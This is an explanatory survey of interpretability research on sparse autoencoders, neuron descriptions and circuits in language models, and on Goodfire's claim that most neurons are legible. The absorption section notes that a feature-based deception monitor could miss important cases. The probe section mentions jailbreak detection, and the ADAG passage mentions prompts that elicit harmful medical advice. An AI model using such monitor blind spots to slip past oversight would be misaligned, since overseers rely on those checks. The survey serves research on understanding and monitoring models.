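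They then tested whether the weights predict real effects. They set a semantic feature to zero on the text that activated it most and measured the change in the score of its top token. For comparison, they removed a non-semantic feature of matching size at the same position. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for non-semantic ones. Some difference is expected, because the researchers picked the semantic features for pointing toward particular tokens. But the experiment shows that later layers do not cancel the features' effect on those tokens' scores. It does not show what most of the other features do. Liu and Deng suggest that some of these direct attention, which a list of tokens would not reveal.

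*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to write a feature's description from its decoder direction alone. The best version, with 27 billion parameters, agreed with existing descriptions for 52% to 81% of features, depending on how the test set was chosen. In a late layer of a model with 1 billion parameters, agreement was as low as 4%. The existing descriptions came from top examples, and the model was trained on descriptions of the same kind, so agreement does not show that the model avoids their errors.

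### Features of untrained networks

A method for finding what a network has learned should find much less in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took the Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. They also used the models as they were before training. They trained SAEs on each version, had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features per SAE, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

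In the largest model, the scores for the random and trained networks overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. This suggests that an SAE can find a "dog" feature in a random network because the word "dog" still enters with the same vector each time, and the layers scramble that vector without erasing it. The description "the word 'dog'" will then be correct, but it describes a regularity of the text that the network did not have to learn.

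Features from the trained and random networks differed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained networks the spread grew with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks most features stayed confined to one or a few tokens. Bricken and colleagues had also found many single-token features when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, and they could make little sense of the rest. In that model and in the smallest Pythia models, trained networks did score higher than random ones. The gap narrowed as the models grew, so the scores became less informative for the models that most need automated description.

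### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. They also built artificial activations with known contents, in which 3,200 features share 100 dimensions and about 20 are active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, SAEs accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. TopK, the fourth, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the similar BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200. The activations clearly contained the information in that case, but good reconstruction did not show which SAE had found it.

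The test on real activations used Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 features. One baseline had random decoder directions that never changed. In another, the decoder directions started at random and could move only a limited distance. A third had a random encoder. GPT-4o-mini described 200 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge which of 100 excerpts activated the feature. With the BatchTopK design, its accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the baseline with limited decoder movement.

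That second baseline was only partly random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so each could reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its start, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The baseline's encoder was also trained. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

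On other tests, the SAE with a fixed random decoder equaled the trained one, at 0.70, when a classifier had to identify a concept such as sentiment from a single feature. With tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. The random-decoder SAE did worse when the researchers edited facts, for instance to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language spoken there, scoring 0.57 to 0.62 compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues call their result a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion for image models. They found that the standard measures of SAE quality correlated neither with each other nor with description scores.

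### Feature absorption

A feature with a sensible description can also fail to fire on inputs that plainly fit it. One cause is feature absorption, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one on some inputs. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" as two directions at right angles, and a mention of a dog contains both at strength 1. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs two activations of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points halfway between them can reconstruct the same vector with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors a "dog" feature that includes the "animal" direction, and an "animal" feature that fires on cats and horses but not on dogs.

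Someone who used the "animal" feature to find every mention of an animal would miss the dogs. The feature's description would probably still score well, because dogs would make up few of the test excerpts and none of the strongest examples. A deception monitor that relied on such a feature could miss the important cases.

More features do not necessarily help. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that in SAEs with ReLU, the inputs on which a given set of features are all active form a region without dents or holes. No set of features can therefore pick out, by all being active together, a concept whose examples surround those of another concept. Zhang and colleagues expect this problem with general concepts that contain specific ones.

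### Comparison with simple probes

Even a flawed set of features might be useful if it did a practical job better than other methods. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAE features could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The standard method is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations with labeled examples. The team reasoned that a classifier restricted to a few meaningful SAE features would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* reports that ordinary probes were almost perfect on new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) absent from the training data, while the SAE features did worse. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced in 2025 that the team would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority because of this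 result and parallel work.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader comparison and also found that SAE probes did worse on average than logistic regression, a standard linear probe. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of other methods brought no consistent gain. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers write that they had wanted SAEs to win, but promising results kept disappearing when they compared SAEs with a strong enough alternative.

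These experiments are strong evidence against using SAEs to detect properties that someone has already named and labeled, but weaker evidence against using them to find unnamed properties, because a probe cannot be trained without labels. Defenders of SAEs have in mind discoveries like the base64 feature for readable text. Kantamneni and colleagues also list some practical successes, including removing bias from a classifier and discovering unwanted features in a model of human preferences, though each comes from a single case and the comparisons vary in rigor. SAEs were still widely used in 2026, and Meng and colleagues built their describing model on the assumption that SAE features are worth explaining.

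### From the feature to the network

A high detection or fuzzing score shows that a description helps a language model identify where the SAE's encoder outputs a positive number, on text like that used in the test. The original network never computes that number. To show that the network uses the feature, an experimenter has to change the network's activations along the decoder direction and check that its behavior changes as the description predicts. The change also has to be larger than the one produced by a comparable random direction.

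Such a test still covers only what the SAE reconstructs, so even a perfect set of feature descriptions would leave out whatever the network computes with the rest of the activations. When Bricken and colleagues replaced their one-layer model's MLP activations with the reconstruction from 4,096 features, the model lost 21% of the MLP's contribution to predicting text. With 131,072 features and a weaker sparsity penalty, it lost 5.5%.

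## Descriptions and circuits for every neuron of Llama 3.1 8B

Describing neurons instead of SAE features avoids this loss, because the network itself computes the neurons' activations. In October 2024, when much of the field was working on SAEs, the research lab Transluce published descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) kept OpenAI's procedure of describing, simulating and scoring, but trained models specifically as the explainer and simulator.

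Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 gated neurons, or 458,752 in total. A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so Choi and colleagues described each neuron twice, once from the texts with its most positive activations and once from those with its most negative. The two descriptions are sometimes related. One neuron activates positively on phrases such as "eastern sierra" and "east coast", and negatively on places in the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound.

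### Choosing among many candidates

Choi and colleagues took their excerpts from chatbot conversations and web text, and split them into three equal parts, one each for writing, choosing among, and testing the descriptions. The first explainer was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave it 10 to 20 of the excerpts with the strongest activations, and marked the most active tokens with braces instead of using OpenAI's list of numbers.

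Individual descriptions were often poor, so the researchers sampled many for each neuron and kept the one with the highest simulation score. For one neuron in the last layer, five descriptions scored 0.86, 0.28, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.01. The best listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", while the worst was "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation".

Prompting a large model to predict activations, as OpenAI had done, was too slow for scoring dozens of candidate descriptions for every pole. Choi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as a simulator that reads a description and an excerpt and predicts the activation on every token at once, on a scale from 0 to 10. Accurate descriptions would have been the ideal training data, but they did not exist yet, so the team trained two simulators in turn. The first learned from randomly chosen candidates,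 many of them bad, but became good enough to rank the candidates for another 2,000 neurons. The second learned from the top-ranked ones.

The researchers also used the rankings to improve the explainer, GPT-4o-mini. It wrote 50 candidate descriptions for each pole of 2,000 neurons, and they fine-tuned it to produce the highest-ranked one directly. They estimate that the original model would need 150 candidates to match the score the tuned model reaches with 50. For the published database, they sampled 25 candidates per pole from the tuned model. Writing and scoring these cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

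### Comparison with a human expert

Choi and colleagues also had a person describe one pole of each of 100 random neurons. The annotator, a co-author, had scored best of four people who tried the task. The annotator saw the same excerpts as the explainer, could revise a description after seeing its score, and made about three attempts per neuron. On fresh text, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. The automatic description scored higher for 75 of the neurons.

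This simulator was trained on machine-written descriptions and might score them too highly, so Choi and colleagues repeated the scoring with Llama 3.1 70B, which they had not tuned for the task. The averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, and the automatic description scored higher for 65 neurons. The advantage is smaller but does not seem to be an artifact of the tuned simulator. The 0.38 average is also fairer to compare with the 0.15 average for GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL, though the models and the test excerpts differ too.

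The explainer had 25 attempts per neuron and the annotator had about three. Choi and colleagues found that the best score rises with the number of attempts, so the comparison doesn't show that the explainer writes better descriptions than a person with the same number of attempts. The scores also don't measure whether people understand the descriptions. Choi and colleagues warn that a tuned simulator can learn associations between wording and activations that mean nothing to a human reader.

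Matching a person also doesn't show that the descriptions are accurate. The scores were based on 20 excerpts with very strong activations for every five random ones, so they could miss the kinds of errors that Huang and colleagues found in GPT-4's best-scoring descriptions. After pilot experiments, Choi and colleagues concluded that they needed a score that also covers related texts on which the neuron should not fire.

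### The comparison of 9.8 and 9.11

Transluce built an interface on top of the database. It shows which neurons are active on a prompt, groups them by their descriptions, and lets the user suppress a group. In one demonstration, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger and made the common error of answering 9.11. The active neurons included groups whose descriptions mentioned Bible verses and the September 11 attacks. Both may explain the error, because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and September 11 comes after September 8. With these neurons suppressed, the model correctly answered 9.8.

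A commenter on *Introducing Transluce*, the founders' announcement of the lab, reported a similar fix. Llama had answered that there are no r's in "berry". The commenter found that neurons related to currency and Indian cities were active, perhaps because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the commenter suppressed them, Llama correctly answered two. This is one user's test of one word, and someone who suppresses enough groups of neurons may sometimes get the right answer by luck.

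A successful fix is evidence that the suppressed neurons contributed to the wrong answer, but weaker evidence that the model was treating 9.8 and 9.11 as Bible verses. The neurons might respond to any two numbers joined by a punctuation mark, and just fire most strongly on Bible verses. Choi and colleagues report that "bible" neurons are active on examples unrelated to the Bible, and mention superposition as a possible cause. They also note that the neurons that most influence an output often have activations below the range the descriptions cover. A description that is correct for the strongest activations can therefore be misleading for the prompt under investigation.

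### Measuring a circuit

The interface shows which neurons are active, but an active neuron may have no effect on the answer. Researchers use circuit tracing to find the units that affect the answer and the connections between them. Most had traced circuits of SAE features or similar learned units, because they believed neurons were uninterpretable. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits made of neurons really are larger than circuits made of these learned units.

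Their main test was subject-verb agreement. Llama 3.1 8B should score "have" higher than "has" after "The secretaries near the cars", and the reverse after "The secretary near the cars". The measure m is the difference between the two scores. For each of four sentence types, they found a circuit from 300 pairs of sentences and evaluated it on 40 others.

To evaluate a circuit, they ran the model with every unit outside the circuit fixed at its average activation:

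faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no units) / (m with the whole model − m with no units)

"No units" means that all units are fixed at their averages. If the verb scores differ by 5 in the whole model, by 1 with no units and by 4.6 with only the circuit, the faithfulness is 3.6 / 4, or 0.9. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but fixes the circuit's units and leaves the others intact. If the difference is then 1.2, the completeness is 0.2 / 4, or 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, which means that the units outside it could not do the task on their own.

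A circuit is sparser if it reaches good values on both measures with fewer units. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately for each token position, so one neuron that matters at two positions counts as two units.

### Activations inside the MLP

Earlier comparisons often used the MLP's output instead of its neurons. Each entry of the output is a weighted sum of the activations of all 14,336 neurons in the layer, and each neuron affects many entries. A circuit made of output entries therefore needs many of them to capture a single neuron's effect.

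Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the MLP, before the network mixes them into the output vector. They suggest that these are better units because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align meaningful quantities with single neurons. The output vector has no preferred axes. Circuits were about 100 times smaller with the activations than with the outputs. Much of the apparent advantage of SAEs had therefore come from comparing them with MLP outputs instead of activations.

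### Attribution, step by step

Testing every neuron by ablation would take too many runs, so researchers estimate the effects from gradients. A gradient measures how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly. The standard method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between two activation values. In this experiment it took ten backward passes (calculations from the output back through the network), and the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits.

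Arora and colleagues switched to a method called RelP, which needs only one backward pass:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record all the activations.
2. For the backward pass, treat some quantities as constants with the values they had on this prompt. These are the attention weights, the divisor that rescales the residual stream, and the factor 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) in SiLU.
3. Calculate the gradient of m with respect to each neuron's activation in this simplified network.
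4. Multiply the gradient by the difference between the neuron's activation on this prompt and on the paired prompt. Without a pair, use the activation itself.
5. Keep the neurons with the highest results.

Step 3 needs a correction for gated neurons, because a gated neuron's activation is the product of two inputs. In the earlier example, the gate input is 2.0 and the up value is −1.5. The frozen factor is about 0.88, so the activation is 0.88 × 2.0 × −1.5, or about −2.64. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives −2.64 for the gate input and −2.64 for the up value. The total is −5.28, twice the activation, and the credit would double again at every gated layer along a path. RelP therefore halves both gradients, so that each input receives −1.32 and the total equals the activation.

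The simplified network is used only to choose the neurons. The evaluation runs on the original model, so a bad approximation would show up as poor faithfulness.

Circuits of about 200 neurons found with RelP were almost perfectly faithful and complete, and about as sparse as circuits of SAE features. The SAE circuits could include the SAE's reconstruction error as a unit, which neuron circuits do not need. Arora and colleagues got broadly similar results with two Gemma 2 models, using integrated gradients.

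This is good evidence against the assumption that small circuits require SAEs, but it is limited to short, templated sentences and a choice between two forms of a verb. A small circuit can also still be hard to understand. In a larger circuit for the "secretaries" sentences, some neurons respond to plural nouns in several languages, but others have descriptions with no obvious relation to grammar.

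The connections are also much less sparse than the neurons. Arora and colleagues estimated each connection by applying RelP to one neuron's direct effect on another, blocking the paths through other neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Arora and colleagues then repeated a case study in which Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The Anthropic researchers used cross-layer transcoders, which replace the MLPs with learned features that can write to several later layers, and found that the model first recalls Texas and then Austin. Arora and colleagues asked whether the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct would show the same two steps without any trained replacement.

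RelP selected 257 neurons for the Dallas question, and the researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as in the Anthropic study: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The match is less striking because the researchers knew the groups in advance and left out the other 234 neurons. Some labels also took interpretation. The description of one "say Austin" neuron is about words ending in "un", and one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston.

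Steering is a better test. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations of each group of neurons by a constant and recorded the model's most likely answer. For five of the six groups, this changed the answer in a way that fit the group's label. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer.

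Arora and colleagues also steered one "say a capital" neuron, described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", on all 50 questions in their dataset. In most cases, changing its activation alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas. Huang and colleagues had found no such neuron in GPT-2 XL, but they used realistic activations from another prompt, whereas Arora and colleagues scaled the activation up and down. Selecting neurons by their estimated effect on the answer may also have helped Arora and colleagues find one.

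### Neurons for the last digit of a sum

An experiment on addition shows how much a neuron's description can differ from its role. Arora and colleagues gave the model 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons that matter only when the sum ends in a particular digit. They scored each neuron by the probability that its attribution is higher for a random sum with that ending than for a random sum without it. The score would be 0.5 for a neuron unrelated to the digit, 1 if its attribution were always higher for sums with that ending, and 0 if it were always lower.

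The researchers found at least one neuron for every digit with a score above 0.9. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 scored 0.999, but its description begins "the conjunction 'and' preceding lists", so someone searching the database for arithmetic neurons would probably have skipped it. The researchers found it because they already suspected that the model tracks the last digit of the sum and had labeled the problems by that digit.

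The description of a neuron for sums ending in 7 mentions years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about American presidents, with only the "201" and "179" marked as active. The neuron therefore fires just before a 7, as one would expect if it makes a 7 more likely. The description covers the texts in which this happens but not the neuron's effect on the output.

### Limits of labeled circuits

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions cover "the what, not the how". Circuits were supposed to explain the how, but Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their method also freezes the attention weights, so its circuits do not explain why the model attends to one word rather than another.

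In a later paper, *ADAG*, the same team (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes that even after someone has found and verified a circuit, "much work remains" to make it understandable. It may still be unclear what each unit does, whether the steps form an algorithm people would recognize, and whether the circuit helps explain other outputs.

They also found a reason descriptions based on short excerpts are inadequate. They took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and traced their strongest activations back to the input. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. In later layers, more of the cause lay further back in the text, where someone reading only the words near the active token would miss it.

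*ADAG* replaces these excerpts with two lists for each neuron in a circuit. One shows how much each input token contributes to the neuron's activation, and the other shows how much the neuron contributes to each likely next token. An algorithm groups neurons with similar lists, and language models describe the groups. On the questions about state capitals, the automatic descriptions predicted the groups' effects on the output with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.65 for human descriptions. For the input tokens, both kinds of description averaged about 0.78. The method also found groups of neurons involved when a prompt gets Llama to give harmful medical advice, and steering them changed the model's behavior.

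A person still has to choose the number of groups and supply prompts that produce the behavior. Each circuit in these experiments also starts from the scores of five candidates for a single next token. A behavior such as misleading a user over a long conversation involves thousands of tokens, and a separate circuit for each would again leave a person with far too much to read.

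## Goodfire's claim that most neurons have one main job

Arora and colleagues' result on neuron circuits, presented at the peer-reviewed machine-learning conference ICML, covered a few tasks in a few models. It did not settle how many of a model's neurons a person could understand. On October 15, 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which makes a much broader claim. It argues that a person can understand most neurons as they are, and that researchers misread the best-known evidence for superposition.

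Cammarata now disputes a view he helped to build. He coauthored *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that introduced superposition to the field with examples from an image model, and he started OpenAI's project to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL. He calls the new essay a working hypothesis and its figures for language models preliminary. Goodfire itself published both the essay and the technical companion study of November 10, and neither had gone through peer review.

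### The V-shape neuron

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition model, became a standard example of polysemanticity because it fires on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata went back to a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and looked for a single feature they might share. He concluded that the neuron detects a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle.

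As the BERT experiment showed, a feature shared by the top examples is weak evidence of what a neuron responds to. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay, unintentionally illustrates the problem. It imagines a neuron that fires on red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, and describes them all as things made in Italy. But Italy makes many other things, and unless the neuron fired on those too, the description would be wrong.

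The V-shape description is better than "cats and cars" because it also predicts how the neuron responds to other images. The neuron fires on the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, and on V-shaped flames, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Hindustan Times adds that it does not fire on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. On October 30, Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. The revised claim is weaker because it allows that the neuron may respond to some V shapes much more than to others.

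Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred such neurons, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share. If so, researchers may often have called a neuron polysemantic because they described it with nouns. He now suggests asking how one would describe the neuron without groups of nouns.

### Recursive generalization

Superposition and Cammarata's alternative, which he calls recursive generalization, differ on why meanings share a neuron. Under superposition, the meanings that share a neuron are close to arbitrary, as long as they seldom occur together. Under recursive generalization, a neuron learns one meaning and then develops related ones from it during training. In Cammarata's example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw the neuron only after training might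 think the two were unrelated.

One plausible reason for such growth is that it reuses an output vector the network already has. If a neuron that fires on "diy" makes words about home repair more likely, it would also be useful after "do it yourself", and training would only have to adjust what activates it. This would help explain why related meanings end up in the same neuron, which the small calculation Bricken and colleagues used to explain polysemantic neurons does not. In that calculation, a neuron that fires for A and B lowers the loss exactly as much as one that fires for A and C, whether or not the meanings are related.

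Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes a case from the essay in which the relation was hard to see. A neuron in a frontier language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on web addresses partly written in base64 and on some Bengali text. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" there too.

Examples like this show that some apparent mixtures have an explanation. It is harder to show that most do, because people can connect almost any two meanings if they are allowed several steps. A good control would mix real pairs of meanings with random pairs and measure how often someone who doesn't know which are which finds a chain for each kind. Evidence from training is better than a chain someone thinks of afterwards, because it shows the order in which the meanings appeared. Cammarata followed neurons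 through training when he retrained InceptionV1 in its original form. Even the least legible neurons he could find took on new meanings that he considers reasonable and close to their earlier ones.

Cammarata also rejects the example that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network stored the car in a combination of neurons and that later neurons could recover it. Superposition requires this recovery, because overlapping features are useful only if the network can still read each one. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit that could serve as an example.

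If Cammarata is right, the field lost its main example of superposition in a real image network. This does not affect the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, which demonstrably stored five features in two dimensions. Cammarata argues that superposition is rare enough in real networks for researchers to ignore, but no single circuit can establish how rare it is.

### Architecture and legibility

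When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost none of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata blames weak tools and an architecture that made the later layers overflow. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, using improvements that other researchers had since devised to help deep layers learn. By his count, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

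This is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks mix concepts simply because they have too few neurons, since the retrained model had no more capacity than the original. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, which split into neurons for particular kinds of car in the larger versions. If a shortage of neurons led to superposition, the smallest networks should have combined unrelated concepts instead.

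The percentage depends on what counts as easy to interpret, and a legible InceptionV1 does not show that networks of other kinds are legible too. A language model has far more to represent than an image classifier. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, provide separate evidence from language that architecture matters. (Korznikov also led the study that gave SAEs random parts.) They trained small transformers with five layers on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. In each MLP of their main model, only the eight most active of 8,192 neurons could pass on their activations:

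MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

V_in holds the neurons' input vectors, and V_out holds their output vectors. TopK SAEs also use the TopK rule, but here the rule is part of the language model.

In the legibility test, GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons from their top examples, then used each description to judge 20 new excerpts, half of which activated the neuron. Guessing would score 0.5.

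| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sparse, 8,192 neurons per layer | 0.866 |
| Ordinary, 8,192 neurons per layer | 0.667 |
| Ordinary, 1,024 neurons per layer | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, 256 neurons per layer | 0.565 |

The ordinary model with 1,024 neurons per layer predicted text about as well as the sparse one, so a difference in ability does not explain the difference in legibility. Width alone does not explain much of it either, because the ordinary model with 8,192 neurons per layer scored only 0.667. The combination of width and sparsity may explain why this approach worked when Bricken and colleagues' very sparse networks still had polysemantic neurons. If only a few neurons are active at a time, the network needs many neurons in total for each to specialize.

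Circuits in the sparse model were also small. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98, and 11 neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of that. One of these neurons responds to hunger, and forcing its activation to a large negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. Korznikov and colleagues tried 15 more prompts, and 14 of them needed fewer than 50 neurons, with a median of 12.

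These results support Cammarata's claim about architecture, but not the claim that ordinary networks are already clean. The ordinary models' neurons scored little better than chance. Cammarata blames such scores on weak tools, and GPT-4o-mini, working only from top examples, is that kind of tool, but it did well on the sparse model. Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary MLP to imitate a sparse one and found that each of its neurons combined about 150 of the sparse neurons, which looks like superposition. However, the ordinary MLP had to compress a network whose features were already separate, and a network that learns directly from text may not end up in the same state.

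The sparse model also allowed a rare check of SAEs against known units. An SAE trained on the output of one MLP should recover the output vectors of its neurons, but the average cosine similarity between each neuron's output vector and the closest SAE direction was only 0.465. A transcoder, which learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, reached 0.709. This supports Cammarata's complaint that a second network can replace the original's units with different ones, at least where the original's units were already legible.

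### Audits of Qwen3-32B and GPT-2 XL

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a set of preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Its neurons are gated, so he counts each neuron's positive and negative poles separately. He estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

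These percentages depend on how many of the weaker activations one includes. One neuron responds most strongly to Donald Trump, and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says that including weak activations mostly adds related meanings like these, and seldom makes a legible neuron illegible. By contrast, the "days of the week" neuron that Huang and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL also fired on company names.

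Whether a neuron looks clean also depends on how the cut-off is set. Suppose a neuron exceeds half its maximum activation on 1,000 of a million tokens. A researcher who examines the top 1% of activations will see 10,000 tokens, 9,000 of them weak, and may find the neuron messy. One who examines only the 1,000 strong activations may find it clean. Cammarata is wary of applying one standard to all neurons and prefers to trust each neuron's own range. That may suit the neurons better, but it also gives more freedom to the person doing the counting.

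Tools can also make a neuron's jobs look less related than they are. One tool, which looked only at the preceding text, reported several unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron, although the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of the neurons in the sets he examined more closely are not arbitrary mixtures, though these samples were small and he considered only strong activations. He at one point removed the overall number from the essay, but restored it because early reviewers felt lost without one.

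Hindustan Times reports a second audit, this one of GPT-2 XL. Using modern AI tools, Cammarata estimates that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons have one main meaning. In 2023, he and his OpenAI colleagues could interpret 1.7% of the model's neurons by their most generous measure. The random error for a sample of 500 is about four percentage points either way, so chance cannot explain the difference.

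But the two figures measure different things. The 2023 project measured how well GPT-4's descriptions predicted a neuron's activations, so a neuron with a single meaning would score poorly if GPT-4 described it badly, as GPT-4 often did. The newer figure is the share of neurons that have one main meaning, according to a researcher working with better tools. A neuron can count toward that share even if nobody can write a description that predicts its activations closely. Measuring the improvement would require scoring new descriptions of the same neurons by the old method, or applying the new criterion to the old descriptions.

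Comparing the 1.7% with the 90% for Qwen3-32B would be even worse, because the models differ as well as the measures. Thezvi makes this point against some of the more excited reactions to the essay. The change from 70% to 90% is more informative, if Cammarata used the same criterion for both. It would suggest that newer models are easier to interpret, whereas in the OpenAI project, scores fell as models grew.

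### What counts as one job

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose. According to IBTimes UK, several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. The neuron for "iy" and "do it yourself" illustrates the disagreement, because it has one job if meanings are grouped by their history but at least two if they are grouped by what the text has in common.

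Cammarata accepts that the figure depends on such decisions, including whether to count closely related idioms in two languages as one thing. He doubts that much depends on the answer, and thinks it is more important to find out why things share a neuron. In a passage quoted by Hyperdimensional, he calls monosemanticity "almost the wrong question" and suggests that a better one is what a neuron lets through and keeps out.

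This reply is reasonable for explaining how networks learn, but less satisfactory for predicting when a neuron will fire. Nobody who knew only that a neuron detects "iy" would expect it to fire on "do it yourself". The history explains the offshoot once someone has found it, but the neuron's description still has to list it, and a monitor that relies on the neuron will still react to both "iy" and "do it yourself".

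Other researchers questioned how much the essay adds. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review report in which Chris Potts of Stanford University says that the essay is little more than a hunch. Evžen Wybitul, in a comment that thezvi quotes, contrasts the excitement of OpenAI employees outside interpretability with the cooler response of researchers in the field, including Leo Gao, who said the work was "fine". Cammarata himself told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far.

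Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer because its business depends on interpretability. *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) reports that the company announced a $150 million funding round in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Some of the warmest praise came from OpenAI, which had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire itself judged what counts as one job, so it matters whether outsiders reach similar numbers, though none of this shows that the measurements are wrong.

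### Removing the weak activations

The companion study replaced some of these judgments with measurements. Tigges and four colleagues, including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has many small MLPs and sends each token through only a few of them. They set out three ways neurons could be poor units. Neurons might seldom have an identifiable role, they might fire strongly on inputs that no short description covers, or they might be hard to describe precisely enough to predict their activations.

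To test how much weak activations matter, they first set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these small MLPs to zero on each run of the model. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. They conclude that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are in the most positive 3% or the most negative 3%. If so, a description that covers only strong activations leaves out less than critics feared.

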